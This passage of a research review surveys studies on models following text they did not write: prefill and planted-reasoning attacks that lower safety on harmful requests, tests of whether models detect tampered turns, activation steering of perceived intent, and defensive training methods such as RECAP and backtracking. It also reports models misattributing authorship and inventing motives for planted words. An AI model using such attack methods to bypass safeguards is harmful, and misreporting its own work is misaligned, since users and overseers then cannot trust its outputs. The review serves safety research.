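Other models also settle early. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning changed Qwen3-4B's answer on only 32% of queries. On average, the model wrote another 760 tokens after its answer last changed. The 32% includes tasks such as choosing a software tool, where the answer almost never changed, so it understates the value of reasoning on harder problems. On multiple-choice questions, the answer changed about half the time.

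Some decisions may come before the reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal activations whether it would use a tool, sometimes before it had written a word. When they altered the activations, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The chain of thought then often justified the new decision, even though the model had never written that decision down.

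Early settling is less common among errors in at least one model. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers questions about pictures. In 33.8% of its errors, the wrong option was ahead by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed ahead. In the rest, the model hadn't settled on its wrong answer by then, so early commitment can't explain all the errors.

### Whether newer models recover better

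Models trained to reason are often better than ordinary chat models at recovering from their own errors. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from 40.8% of detected failures on a set of maths problems, against 17.8% for chat models, but that chat models recovered more often on a test of logical reading. The advantage therefore seems to depend on having steps to recompute, as with Tsui's sums.

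*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest sign that reasoning models are getting better at correcting planted mistakes. The researchers put arithmetic mistakes into the reasoning of three R1-Distill models and the newer Qwen3-4B. On school maths problems, the older models openly corrected the mistake less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B did so 42.7% of the time, and 81.9% of the time on a harder set.

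In 55% to 78% of the school maths cases, the older models reached a wrong conclusion in the chain of thought but still gave the right final answer. The newer model, Qwen3-4B, gave the right final answer 62.8% of the time, including cases where its chain of thought had also reached a wrong conclusion. On these problems, it was therefore much more likely to correct itself openly, but not clearly more likely to answer correctly.

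Phan and colleagues found that the silent corrections persisted even when they hid the question, so the models weren't just solving the problem again. Reasoning models therefore don't always follow their chain of thought, because a wrong conclusion can remain uncorrected in the reasoning without determining the answer.

Such corrections were much rarer for natural mistakes. On the unaltered problems, models reached the right answer in at most about 11% of the cases where their reasoning was wrong, a share calculated from the published results. Tsui's test of real mistakes suggested the likely reason, which is that models often lack the ability to fix what they got wrong. Success at repairing planted errors therefore probably overstates how well a model can repair its own.

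It is also unclear how far these results apply to leading commercial models. Yang and colleagues couldn't test OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet because outsiders had no access to either model's reasoning. They point out that restricting access doesn't keep out all outside text. If a model searches the web or runs code while it reasons, the results may contain text written by someone else.

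## Whether models recognise and resist words they did not write

The models that Yang and colleagues tested mostly treated planted thoughts as their own and followed them. If commitment to their own words explains this, models should be more likely to drop a passage when they recognise that they did not write it. Testing this requires measuring both detection, which is saying that a passage is not one's own, and resistance, which is not following it. A model can say that a passage is not its own and still follow it, or reject it without mentioning its source. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured both detection and resistance in the same conversations.

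### Why the questions were trivial

Harmful text is unsuitable for this experiment because a model that breaks off from a planted plan for a crime may have recognised the plan as someone else's, or may be refusing as it would whoever wrote it. Similarly, a model may reject a planted political opinion because an assistant like itself wouldn't say such a thing. Wang and colleagues therefore asked about everyday choices, such as a ceramic mug or a glass tumbler. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

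A planted preference can only conflict with a preference that the model already has. The researchers put each question to the model in seven wordings and kept it only if the model chose the same option every time. Without this filter, a model with no settled preference would often contradict the planted text by chance and appear to resist it. A model that chose at random between two options would pass the filter on one question in 64, or about 24 of the 1,527. Claude Opus 4.5 passed on 652, so chance can explain only a few of its preferences.

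Because of the filter, each model also answered a different set of questions, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. Only eight models both accepted prefills and had enough stable preferences. Repeating the experiment on newer models will be hard. Of the five models tested in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), which include Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Claude Haiku 4.5 lets outsiders write the start of an answer.

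### Three places to plant a preference

One question was whether the model would choose indie games or blockbuster games. Opus 4.5 normally chooses indie games. Wang and colleagues planted the opposite preference in three different places:

| Place | Planted text | What Opus 4.5 did next |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Thoughts drawn to the scale and polish of blockbusters, cut off mid-sentence | Remembered that smaller games had been among its most memorable, and chose indie games |
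| Answer | An opening of about 25 words in praise of blockbusters, cut off mid-sentence | Finished the praise, then said that it would lean toward indie games itself |
| Past turn | A complete earlier reply choosing blockbusters, followed by a user asking for one final answer | Chose indie games straight away |

All three count as resistance. To measure detection, the researchers then asked the model whether someone else had inserted any of its earlier text. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

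The three kinds of tampering differ in more than location. The model that wrote the planted reasoning was told to hedge and not reach a conclusion, whereas the planted openings had to state a clear position. Undecided reasoning is easier to reverse. Outsiders also can't edit Opus 4.5's real reasoning, so the researchers put an imitation in the visible answer, as Brůna and colleagues did with Gemini and Haiku.

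### What Claude Opus 4.5 noticed

When the planted reasoning opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 67.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one on planted text and one on genuine text:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of planted texts disowned} + \text{share of genuine texts accepted}}{2}$$

Opus 4.5 never disowned a genuine text, so the second share is 100%. The score of 67.6% is the average of the two shares, so the first, the share of planted reasoning it caught, must be 35.2%. Opus 4.5 therefore missed about two thirds of the planted reasoning, but it was right whenever it did object. A model that always gave the same answer, whether "me" or "not me", would score 50%.

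Opus 4.5 resisted the planted reasoning 48.6% of the time. The table shows how often it resisted and failed to resist, with and without detecting that the reasoning was planted. Two of the figures are calculated from the published rates.

| | Resisted | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 24% | 11% |
| Not detected | 25% | 40% |

Opus 4.5 resisted about 69% of the planted reasoning that it detected and 38% of the rest. This appears to fit the commitment explanation, but resistance may have led to detection, because the model was asked about authorship after it had answered. In one case, Opus 4.5 justified its suspicion by pointing out that the reasoning favoured saltwater while the answer said freshwater, a contradiction that existed because it had resisted the reasoning.

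The pattern differed for the other kinds of tampering. With planted openings, Opus 4.5 detected the text but followed it in 28% of cases, and resisted it without detecting it in 12%. With a planted past turn, it detected the text but followed it in 4% of cases, and resisted it without detecting it in 28%.

Across all the models, kinds of tampering and directions of argument, the correlation between balanced accuracy and resistance was only 0.08, so how well a model detects planted text barely predicts how often it resists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disowned 89% of the planted reasoning that opposed its preferences. Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 disowned almost nothing, yet all four sometimes returned to their own preferences. A single model can still show a link despite the low overall correlation, as Opus 4.5 did in its results on reasoning.

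### Style and preference

Wang and colleagues next tested what detection and resistance each depend on. The tested model had written the planted text itself, on instruction, so the text was already partly in its style. The researchers had other models rephrase it without changing the arguments. They also compared text that opposed the tested model's preference with text that supported it.

A foreign style multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. Text that opposed their preferences multiplied the odds by only 1.7 to 1.8. Gemini 3 Flash was the exception: opposing text multiplied its odds of detection by 3.7, and style made no difference.

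Resistance showed the reverse pattern. The odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32.4 times higher, depending on the model, when the planted text opposed the model's preference, while style had small effects in both directions. The large ratios are partly an artefact of the measure. A model unaffected by planted text would always give its usual answer, so it would count as resisting every text that opposed its preference and none that supported it.

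Questions on which Opus 4.5 had been less consistent provide better evidence that preferences matter. The more consistently the model had chosen an option before the tampering, the more often it returned to that option afterwards, but how often it detected the tampering hardly changed. The strength of a preference therefore affects whether the model returns to it, even when all the tampered texts oppose that preference.

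Models vary widely in how often they detect planted text written in an extreme style. When the researchers had the planted text rewritten in pirate dialect, Opus 4.5 disowned 93% of it and Sonnet 4.5 nearly all of it, while DeepSeek V3 accepted all 2,076 such passages as its own. Haiku 4.5 disowned only 37%, yet it almost never followed harmful prefills in Brůna and colleagues' experiment, so its resistance there probably doesn't depend on recognising text it didn't write.

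Detection fell when the planted text imitated the model more closely. The researchers gave the model five of its own ordinary answers to copy when it wrote the planted text, and Opus 4.5's detection rate dropped from 34% to 6% for reasoning and from 35% to zero for openings. Resistance also fell in all three Claude models, though by less. This somewhat supports the commitment explanation, because the models were less likely to drop text that passed more easily for their own. However, the better imitations may also have contained arguments that the models found more persuasive, and changing only the style had no consistent effect on resistance.

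The researchers also tried 331 more serious questions, about ethics and about traits such as seeking power. Opus 4.5's resistance to planted reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, but its balanced accuracy at recognising that reasoning fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, barely above chance. When it objected, it said that the question was loaded or that it had been overthinking, and almost never that someone else had written the text. These results support using trivial questions in the main experiment. Treating resistance as a sign of recognition would have suggested that Opus 4.5 recognised planted text much better on serious subjects, when it actually recognised it less well.

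### Asking differently and warning in advance

Opus 4.5 could recognise much more planted text than the main results suggest. When Wang and colleagues let it reason before saying who had written the text, its balanced accuracy on opposing reasoning rose from 72% to 96%. The 72% comes from a separate run of the standard question. Not mentioning a prefill attack lowered accuracy for every kind of tampering.

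When given time to reason, Opus 4.5 could also explain its suspicions. For planted reasoning, 97% of the explanations cited an odd structure, usually the visible tags around the reasoning. The tags probably don't fully account for its suspicions, since the published examples of genuine answers in this condition contain the same tags, and Opus 4.5 rarely disowned genuine answers. For planted openings, it mostly cited a voice unlike its own, and for past turns it also often cited a contradiction with its later answer.

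In another test, the researchers warned Opus 4.5 at the start of the conversation that some of its text might have been inserted. With the warning, the model detected opposing text 24 to 28 percentage points more often and resisted it 17 to 45 points more often. But when the earlier turn was genuine, the model's final answer also departed from it more often, in 12% of cases rather than 1%.

The warning told Opus 4.5 about the tampering, but it also told the model not to be steered by text it hadn't written. Some of the extra resistance may therefore come from following that instruction rather than from knowing about the tampering. A warning that only stated the facts would have been a better test of the commitment explanation.

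### Noticing without being asked

Users don't normally ask a model whether it wrote its side of the conversation. Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations from public datasets, replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source, and gave them to 14 models. When asked only to continue the conversation, each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies.

The same models often did much better when asked to rate how suspicious a turn was. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, a turn was replaced with an irrelevant passage about a software tool. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the chance of tampering at 100% when asked, but when told to continue, it went on with the original subject without mentioning the passage.

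These models hadn't written the original turns either, so the test measured whether they could spot a change of source rather than recognise their own words. Even asking models directly about authorship can measure something else. When the researchers asked models about records of programming work, Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones, while Opus 4.6 denied making most of its own successful attempts.

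*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 open models by altering their answers while they were still writing them. Each time a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "rowboat". Depending on the model, they remarked on the odd word in 1% to 46% of answers, but they said that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1% of all answers. Some models accepted responsibility for the word. Qwen2.5-72B apologised for writing "rowboat", and Gemma 3 27B said that it had been trying to be playful.

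The test made it hard for models to report the tampering accurately, because the software also replaced "the" whenever a model tried to name the missing word. Even so, every model became less certain of its next words after a substitution, including those that almost never remarked on it.

### Altered reasoning

Reasoning models also seem poor at noticing changes to their chains of thought. In an informal 2025 test, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B rarely flagged edits, although they were more likely to notice ones that contradicted instructions or affected a decision. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, which tested four open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5.

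Napa and colleagues altered half of the chains of thought and asked the models which ones had changed. The models did no better than chance when they weren't warned that changes were possible. When they were warned, their accuracy was usually only slightly above 50%, and often not significantly so. They did this poorly even on some drastic changes, such as deleting the second half of the reasoning or replacing all of it with another model's.

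The models were better at finding a single irrelevant step if they knew that someone had inserted one, locating it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one set of questions. They located a deleted or paraphrased step less than 10% of the time. An irrelevant step stands out to any reader, so a model can find it without being familiar with its own way of thinking.

The comparison most relevant to the commitment explanation used chains of thought from other models. If a model recognised its own reasoning especially well, it should have been better at detecting changes to it than changes to another model's. Napa and colleagues found no significant difference for any of the four models. This fits the results on planted maths reasoning, in which models often continued reasoning unrelated to the question. They may have had little ability to tell that the reasoning wasn't theirs.

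### A planted word and an altered intention

Wang and colleagues studied only what models wrote. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) altered the internal states of models, mainly Claude Opus 4.1, to find out what information they use to judge whether an output was intended.

Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but supplied an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When the user asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. Lindsey then repeated the exchange, but added a pattern of activations associated with bread while the model processed the original sentence, before the planted word appeared. The model now tended to accept the word as intentional, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it.

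Two controls rule out simpler explanations. Adding the pattern for some other word didn't have the same effect, so disturbing the model's activity didn't by itself explain the result. Adding the pattern for "bread" only after the planted word didn't work either, so the pattern's presence when the model answered the question wasn't enough. The model seems to compare the word with a record of what it had been about to say, and altering that record changed its answer.

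A less striking interpretation is that the added pattern may have made the sentence itself seem to be about bread, so that "bread" looked like a sensible response. Opus 4.1 could still copy the sentence correctly, which shows that the pattern hadn't overwritten the words, but the pattern could have changed what the model associated with them. Lindsey acknowledges that the model could be drawing on anything between the raw text and a fully formed intention.

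The ability is also unreliable. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and weaker or almost absent in other Claude models. Lindsey also tested whether models could report a concept added to their activations when no word had been planted, and Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated this second test on open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* and found that the models could detect that something was wrong but could not reliably identify the added concept. The particular concept did matter in the experiment with planted words, so the two abilities probably work differently.

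Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, obtained a similar result on the open model Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. The model selects a food while processing the question and stores results that later tokens can draw on. The researchers replaced these stored results with those from a request to describe haggis. The model could then deny writing its own answer about another food, or accept a planted answer about haggis as its own.

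The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict, so Llama seems to make the comparison when asked. The researchers also found that models react to their own text in a way that doesn't depend on this comparison. Each of five models was more certain of the next word when reading its own answers than when reading another model's. Interfering with Llama's internal signal for surprising text didn't change its explicit verdict, so the two kinds of recognition apparently use different mechanisms.

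### Whether recognition frees a model

The weak link between detection and resistance looks like evidence against the commitment explanation. Opus 4.5 often followed planted openings that it then said it hadn't written. If these openings had influenced the model only because they seemed to be its own words, recognising them as foreign should have removed the influence.

But the researchers asked about authorship only after the model had answered, so its reply doesn't show what it had recognised while writing. If Opus 4.5 works like Llama, it may have compared the text with its intentions only when asked. It could then have treated the words as its own throughout the answer and still said "not me" afterwards. Telling the model beforehand who wrote the text avoids this problem. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed Gemma's first answer to another model, Gemma's tendency to keep that answer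 practically disappeared.

Lindsey's experiment supports the commitment explanation in a different way. A model can be committed to its own words only if it somehow distinguishes them from other words, and Opus 4.1's judgement of whether a word was its own depended on more than whose turn the word appeared in. This may also explain why foreign reasoning had so little effect in some experiments, since it wouldn't match anything the model had been about to write. However, Lindsey measured only whether the model claimed the word, and nobody has shown that a model induced to claim "bread" would then defend it or act on it.

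Some of the replies that Wang and colleagues collected show that a model can accept a planted reply as its own and still not stick to it. Opus 4.5 normally preferred a private nook to an open-plan office. After a planted reply in favour of the open-plan office, it still chose the nook, and it made up a motive for the planted reply, explaining that its first answer had leaned toward "what sounds good socially".

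## Training models to overrule flawed reasoning

Models may rarely go against their own earlier words partly because their training included few examples of it, and developers can add such examples. Qi and colleagues did so for visible answers, and training on 256 examples that included recoveries from a harmful opening made short prefills mostly ineffective. Peng, Chen and colleagues applied a similar idea to the chain of thought in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2026), using a method called RECAP. They first released the method in October 2025 and revised the paper in August 2026.

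### Two hundred words from another model

Peng and colleagues first measured how much a short piece of another model's reasoning could steer a model. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and six reasoning models. Five were DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, named here DSQwen or DSLlama after their base models. At the start of each chain of thought, the researchers planted the first 200 words of another model's reasoning about the same request. These words came from either DSQwen-1.5B, the least safe of the five, or DSQwen-32B, the safest. The model could then keep reasoning before it answered.

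The table shows the safety scores, meaning the share of answers that a judge model rated as safe.

| Model | Nothing planted | Reasoning from DSQwen-1.5B | Reasoning from DSQwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSQwen-1.5B | 14.0% | 13.3% | 51.1% |
| DSQwen-7B | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| DSLlama-8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| DSQwen-14B | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| DSQwen-32B | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

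DSQwen-32B lost the most, falling from 72.2% to 35.1%. For the other four DeepSeek models, the paper reports that unsafe reasoning lowered scores by 36.4% on average and safer reasoning raised them by 91.7%. These are relative changes; in percentage points, the average loss was 21 and the average gain was 20. Most of the 91.7% comes from DSQwen-1.5B, whose score rose by 265% from a very low start. The other three gained 34% on average, though DSQwen-14B hardly changed.

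Planting text had little effect in itself, since DSQwen-1.5B and DSQwen-32B scored about the same as usual when they continued from their own reasoning. The effect depended on how safe the source of the reasoning was compared with the model that continued it. Even DSQwen-32B's reasoning made Qwen3-4B less safe, because Qwen3-4B was already the safer model.

The same thing happened in maths, where following earlier reasoning can help. DSQwen-1.5B's accuracy on a standard set of problems rose from 77.8% to 91.2% when it continued from DSQwen-32B's reasoning, while DSQwen-32B's fell from 89.8% to 82.8% when it continued from DSQwen-1.5B's. These results don't show whether the models treated the planted reasoning as their own, because it always appeared in their own chain of thought.

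### How RECAP works

RECAP is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each task several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts every attempt from the user's request. Peng and colleagues argue that this, together with a reward that depends only on the final answer, gives the model little practice at recovering from bad reasoning.

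They therefore started some attempts with flawed reasoning. For harmful requests, they had DSQwen-7B write five chains of thought, kept one that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and planted its first 500 words. For harmless requests, they trained a copy of DSQwen-7B to be overcautious and planted its reasons for refusing. A model that followed the planted reasoning would earn a low reward. To earn a high one, it had to overrule what appeared to be its own reasoning and refuse the harmful request or help with the harmless one.

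The training set contained 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 maths problems. The researchers planted reasoning for half of the requests and none of the maths problems. Other models scored the final answers for safety or helpfulness, but the reasoning was not scored.

Leaving out a limit on how far a single update can move the model, training maximises

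$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\ \sum_{t=\ell+1}^{T_i} r_{i,t}(\theta)\,A_i\right],\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of attempts at one request (16 in this case), $T_i$ is the length of attempt $i$, and $\ell$ is the length of the planted text, which is zero if there is none. $N$ is the number of tokens the model wrote itself across all the attempts. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ is the updated model's probability of writing token $t$ divided by that of the model that made the attempt. $R_i$ is the reward for the final answer, and $A_i$ measures how much better attempt $i$ did than the others.

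Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts end in a safe answer and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so $A_i$ is about 1.73 for the safe attempts and −0.58 for the others. Training then makes all the tokens in the safe attempts more likely, including those where the model changed course.

The inner sum starts at $\ell+1$, so the planted tokens get no learning signal. If they did, each successful recovery would also teach the model to write the unsafe reasoning that came before it.

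### What the training changed

Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same 5,000 prompts. These results are for DSLlama-8B. The planted reasoning in the test came from DSQwen-1.5B, which had supplied none of the reasoning used in training.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, safe answers | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
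| The same, with unsafe reasoning planted | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| WildJailbreak (disguised harmful requests), safe answers | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Fortress (expert-written attacks), safe answers | 60.8% | 68.9% | 86.8% |
| XSTest (harmless requests that look harmful), helpful answers | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |

When unsafe reasoning was planted, RECAP cut the share of unsafe answers from about 21% to just over 1%. Results were similar for DSQwen-14B, whose safety score was 49.2% before training, 80.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 98.1% after RECAP. The advantage also held without an AI judge. Three people rated 250 of the answers to harmful and disguised requests, and judged 92.8% of RECAP's answers safe, compared with 82.0% of those from ordinary reinforcement learning.

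It is less clear whether RECAP reduced the influence of planted reasoning. Planted reasoning multiplied DSLlama-8B's odds of an unsafe answer by about 1.7 before training, about 8 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and about 4 after RECAP. The last figure is very uncertain because it is based on roughly one unsafe answer in 313 without planted reasoning and four with it. RECAP made unsafe answers rare both with and without planted reasoning, so too few remain to tell whether the *relative* effect of the planting shrank.

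The improvement on WildJailbreak and Fortress is more surprising, since neither test involves planted reasoning. RECAP also helped against three kinds of attack that were not in its training: hiding the request in programming tasks, rewriting it as part of an innocent scenario, and adding optimised text. On these attacks, 52–71% of DSLlama-8B's answers were safe after ordinary reinforcement learning, compared with 79–88% after RECAP.

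One possible reason is that a disguised request can lead a model to write unsafe reasoning itself, and RECAP trains models to abandon such reasoning. On WildJailbreak, Peng and colleagues did find more self-reflection after RECAP, in 74.2% of answers compared with 43.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

They also checked whether the model was just reacting to the end of the planted text. In 68.9% of cases, the first sign of reflection came after the first quarter of the model's own reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because that reasoning can be short. For DSQwen-14B it averaged about 200 tokens in this test, so a quarter would be only about 50.

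### When there is no reasoning left to revise

In a harsher test, the researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with unsafe reasoning, so the model had to begin its visible answer immediately. DSLlama-8B's safety score was 70.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 98.1% after RECAP. DSQwen-14B's scores were 73.5% and 96.5%. The paper gives no scores for the models before training.

DSLlama-8B did almost as well in this test, where it couldn't reflect in its chain of thought, as when it could go on reasoning (98.7%). Such reflection therefore can't be the only way RECAP protects a model. The model must also have learned to disregard unsafe reasoning when it starts to answer.

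In another test, researchers planted unsafe reasoning, let the model respond, told it to disregard everything so far, and planted the same reasoning again. Over three rounds, the safety score fell from 79.2% to 69.7% for models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but only from 98.7% to 97.4% for those trained with RECAP.

Replacing all of a model's reasoning had a much larger effect here than in Brůna and colleagues' experiment, where it had almost no effect unless they also planted the first words of the answer. How often the models refuse direct requests doesn't fully explain the difference. After ordinary reinforcement learning, DSQwen-14B answered 99.0% of direct requests safely, but more than a quarter of its answers were unsafe when its reasoning was replaced.

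The source of the planted reasoning is a more promising explanation. Peng and colleagues took it from close relatives of the models they tested, while Brůna and colleagues took it from a much weaker, unrelated model. In other experiments, planted reasoning worked better when it resembled the model's own.

The amount of safety training probably matters too. The distilled models had received little before these experiments, which then trained them with ordinary reinforcement learning for one pass over 2,000 safety-related prompts. The commercial models in the other experiment had presumably received far more, which could make a refusal at the start of an answer harder to reverse.

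Where the text was planted explains less of the gap, because DeepSeek V4 Flash didn't follow the planted reasoning even when it was in the real chain of thought. The two teams also used different requests and different standards for what counted as a harmful answer, so part of the gap may come from differences in measurement.

### Which parts of the method mattered

To find out how much planting is useful, Peng and colleagues trained DSLlama-8B with unsafe reasoning planted in different shares of the harmful prompts. They left out the maths problems and planted nothing in harmless requests.

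| Harmful prompts with planted reasoning | Safe answers, reasoning planted | Safe answers, WildJailbreak | Helpful answers, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 69.2% | 90.4% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 67.2% | 96.0% |
| 50% | 96.5% | 79.3% | 92.0% |
| 75% | 96.8% | 85.8% | 91.2% |
| 100% | 97.4% | 80.4% | 89.8% |

The paper says that every level of planting improved safety on both direct requests and jailbreaks, but at 25% the WildJailbreak score was slightly lower than with no planting. The model trained with planting on every harmful prompt did best on planted reasoning but scored about five points lower on WildJailbreak than the 75% version. The researchers' explanation is that it never practised starting safe reasoning by itself.

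Planting *safe* reasoning on harmful prompts during training was far worse than planting none. The safety score fell from 97.4% to 71.9% on direct requests and from 63.4% to 33.9% on WildJailbreak. The model could earn its reward by continuing good reasoning it hadn't written, which is easy for a model, so it evidently learned little about producing such reasoning itself.

Longer planted passages generally worked better up to 500 words. At 700 words, the model's score on planted reasoning and its helpfulness on XSTest both declined.

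### Taking words back

With RECAP, the model contradicts its earlier reasoning in ordinary words. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes an older approach, which trains models to write a reset marker when an answer becomes unsafe and then begin again. The software removes everything before the marker, so the user sees only the second attempt. The first attempt stays in the model's context, which may help it write a safer second one.

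In the first of two training stages, the models learned from examples in which an unsafe opening led to a reset and a safe answer. This hardly changed their behaviour, and the Llama-3-8B version reset only 0.2% of the time on a set of harmful requests. In the second stage, the models learned from pairs of answers to prefer a reset over carrying on with an unsafe answer, and a safe answer over an interruption that led to an unsafe one. The reset rate then rose to 49.9%.

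After both stages, unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B fell from 5.3% to 1.5%. Prefilling an agreeing opening succeeded on 85.0% of requests with ordinary training and on 2.6% with backtracking. Zhang and colleagues point out that they didn't train the models against attacks, but their training examples were unsafe openings that the model had to abandon, which are very close to prefill attacks. An attack that rewrote the request itself still succeeded 37.0% of the time.

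A full reset is wasteful if only one sentence of a long answer is unsafe. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) let a model return to any earlier point and replace only the faulty passage. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) simplified this by having the model output the number of tokens to delete. During reinforcement learning, the model received a reward of 1 for a safe answer, whether or not it had needed to correct it. It received a penalty of 0.5 for a needless deletion and a penalty of 1 for an unsafe answer it left uncorrected.

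The trained models gave harmful answers to 1–2% of harmful requests taken from real conversations, compared with 24–28% for the original models, and their general ability was unchanged. When Sel and colleagues stopped one of the trained models from deleting anything, its rate rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the original model. Most of the improvement therefore came from deleting harmful text after starting it, rather than from starting it less often.

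A deletion command removes the contradiction that a late refusal would otherwise leave in the finished answer. The model can then be consistent with everything that remains, so these methods may avoid consistency pressure more than they reduce it.

Peng and colleagues also trained DSLlama-8B to backtrack. When unsafe reasoning was planted, the model's safety score was 67.5%, compared with 79.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the 2024 backtracking method wasn't designed for reasoning models and didn't use reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts.

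### Judging an option apart from having chosen it

These methods teach models to reject *unsafe* text. A more direct way to reduce commitment would be to teach a model that having chosen an option isn't a reason to favour it. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this on four models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, in *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*.

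Kumaran and colleagues called a model's tendency to keep a visible first answer "choice-supportive bias". Zhuang and colleagues instead measured how a model describes options after choosing one. The model picked one of five invented options, each with three good, three bad and three neutral features. It then explained the neutral features, and GPT-4o rated how favourable each explanation was from −5 to 5. GPT-4o-mini averaged 1.76 for the option it had chosen and −2.54 for those it had rejected.

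The researchers then trained the models on 2,500 invented examples. In 2,000 of these, a model had to assess the same features both in a chosen option and in a rejected one. The other 500 rewarded attention to the facts provided. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap between the two ratings fell from 4.30 to 0.23.

In another test, the models had to recall which features belonged to which option. Before training, GPT-4o-mini was 32 percentage points more accurate about its chosen option than about the rejected ones. After training, it was 7 points *less* accurate about the chosen one, so the training slightly overcorrected. Averaged over the four models, the bias fell by 94.3% in the rating test and 81.5% in the recall test. These are relative reductions, and one model had little bias to begin with (its two ratings differed by 0.46).

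Training on the 2,000 paired examples alone cut the bias in ratings by 88.2% but increased the bias in recall by 20.5%. Asking the untrained models to reason step by step also cut the bias in ratings by 88.2%, but it more than doubled the bias in recall. Reducing bias in one task evidently doesn't guarantee reducing it in another.

Of these methods, this one comes closest to training away commitment itself, because it changes only whether the model had chosen the option. However, the tests closely resembled the training examples and didn't include planted reasoning or harmful requests. Zhuang and colleagues also didn't check whether the trained models switched options more readily, and a model might describe a rejected option fairly but still not switch to it.

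### Later tests of RECAP

The most informative later comparison is with *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a rival method that trains a model on its own mistakes. The paper argues that reasoning planted in advance covers only some of the ways a model can go wrong, and becomes less relevant as training changes the model. During training, a second model monitors the reasoning token by token. When the reasoning becomes unsafe, the software cuts it off and stores it, and the model later has to continue from that point to a safe answer. New failures gradually replace old ones in the store.

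The team compared their method with RECAP and ordinary reinforcement learning on three models. On four sets of jailbreaks, RECAP beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of about 3 percentage points on DSQwen-7B and 5 on DSLlama-8B, but did about 1 point worse on Qwen3-8B. RECAP's gains were much smaller than those Peng and colleagues reported. On WildJailbreak, for example, RECAP improved DSLlama-8B's score by 5 points in the team's comparison and by 16 in the original paper.

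This is at most a partial failure to replicate. The two teams used different training prompts, and ordinary reinforcement learning had already brought DSLlama-8B to 87.8% on WildJailbreak in the later test, which left less room for improvement. The later test was also run by the developers of a competing method, who had less reason to optimize RECAP. Peng and colleagues found a gain of 10 points on the same benchmark with the smaller Qwen3-4B.

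The models did worse on a test with subtler reasoning, which began harmlessly and gradually made a harmful request seem less serious. With RECAP, DSQwen-7B gave safe answers only 2.0% of the time and DSLlama-8B 10.5%. Training on the models' own failures raised these scores to 23.5% and 37%, but most of the answers were still unsafe.

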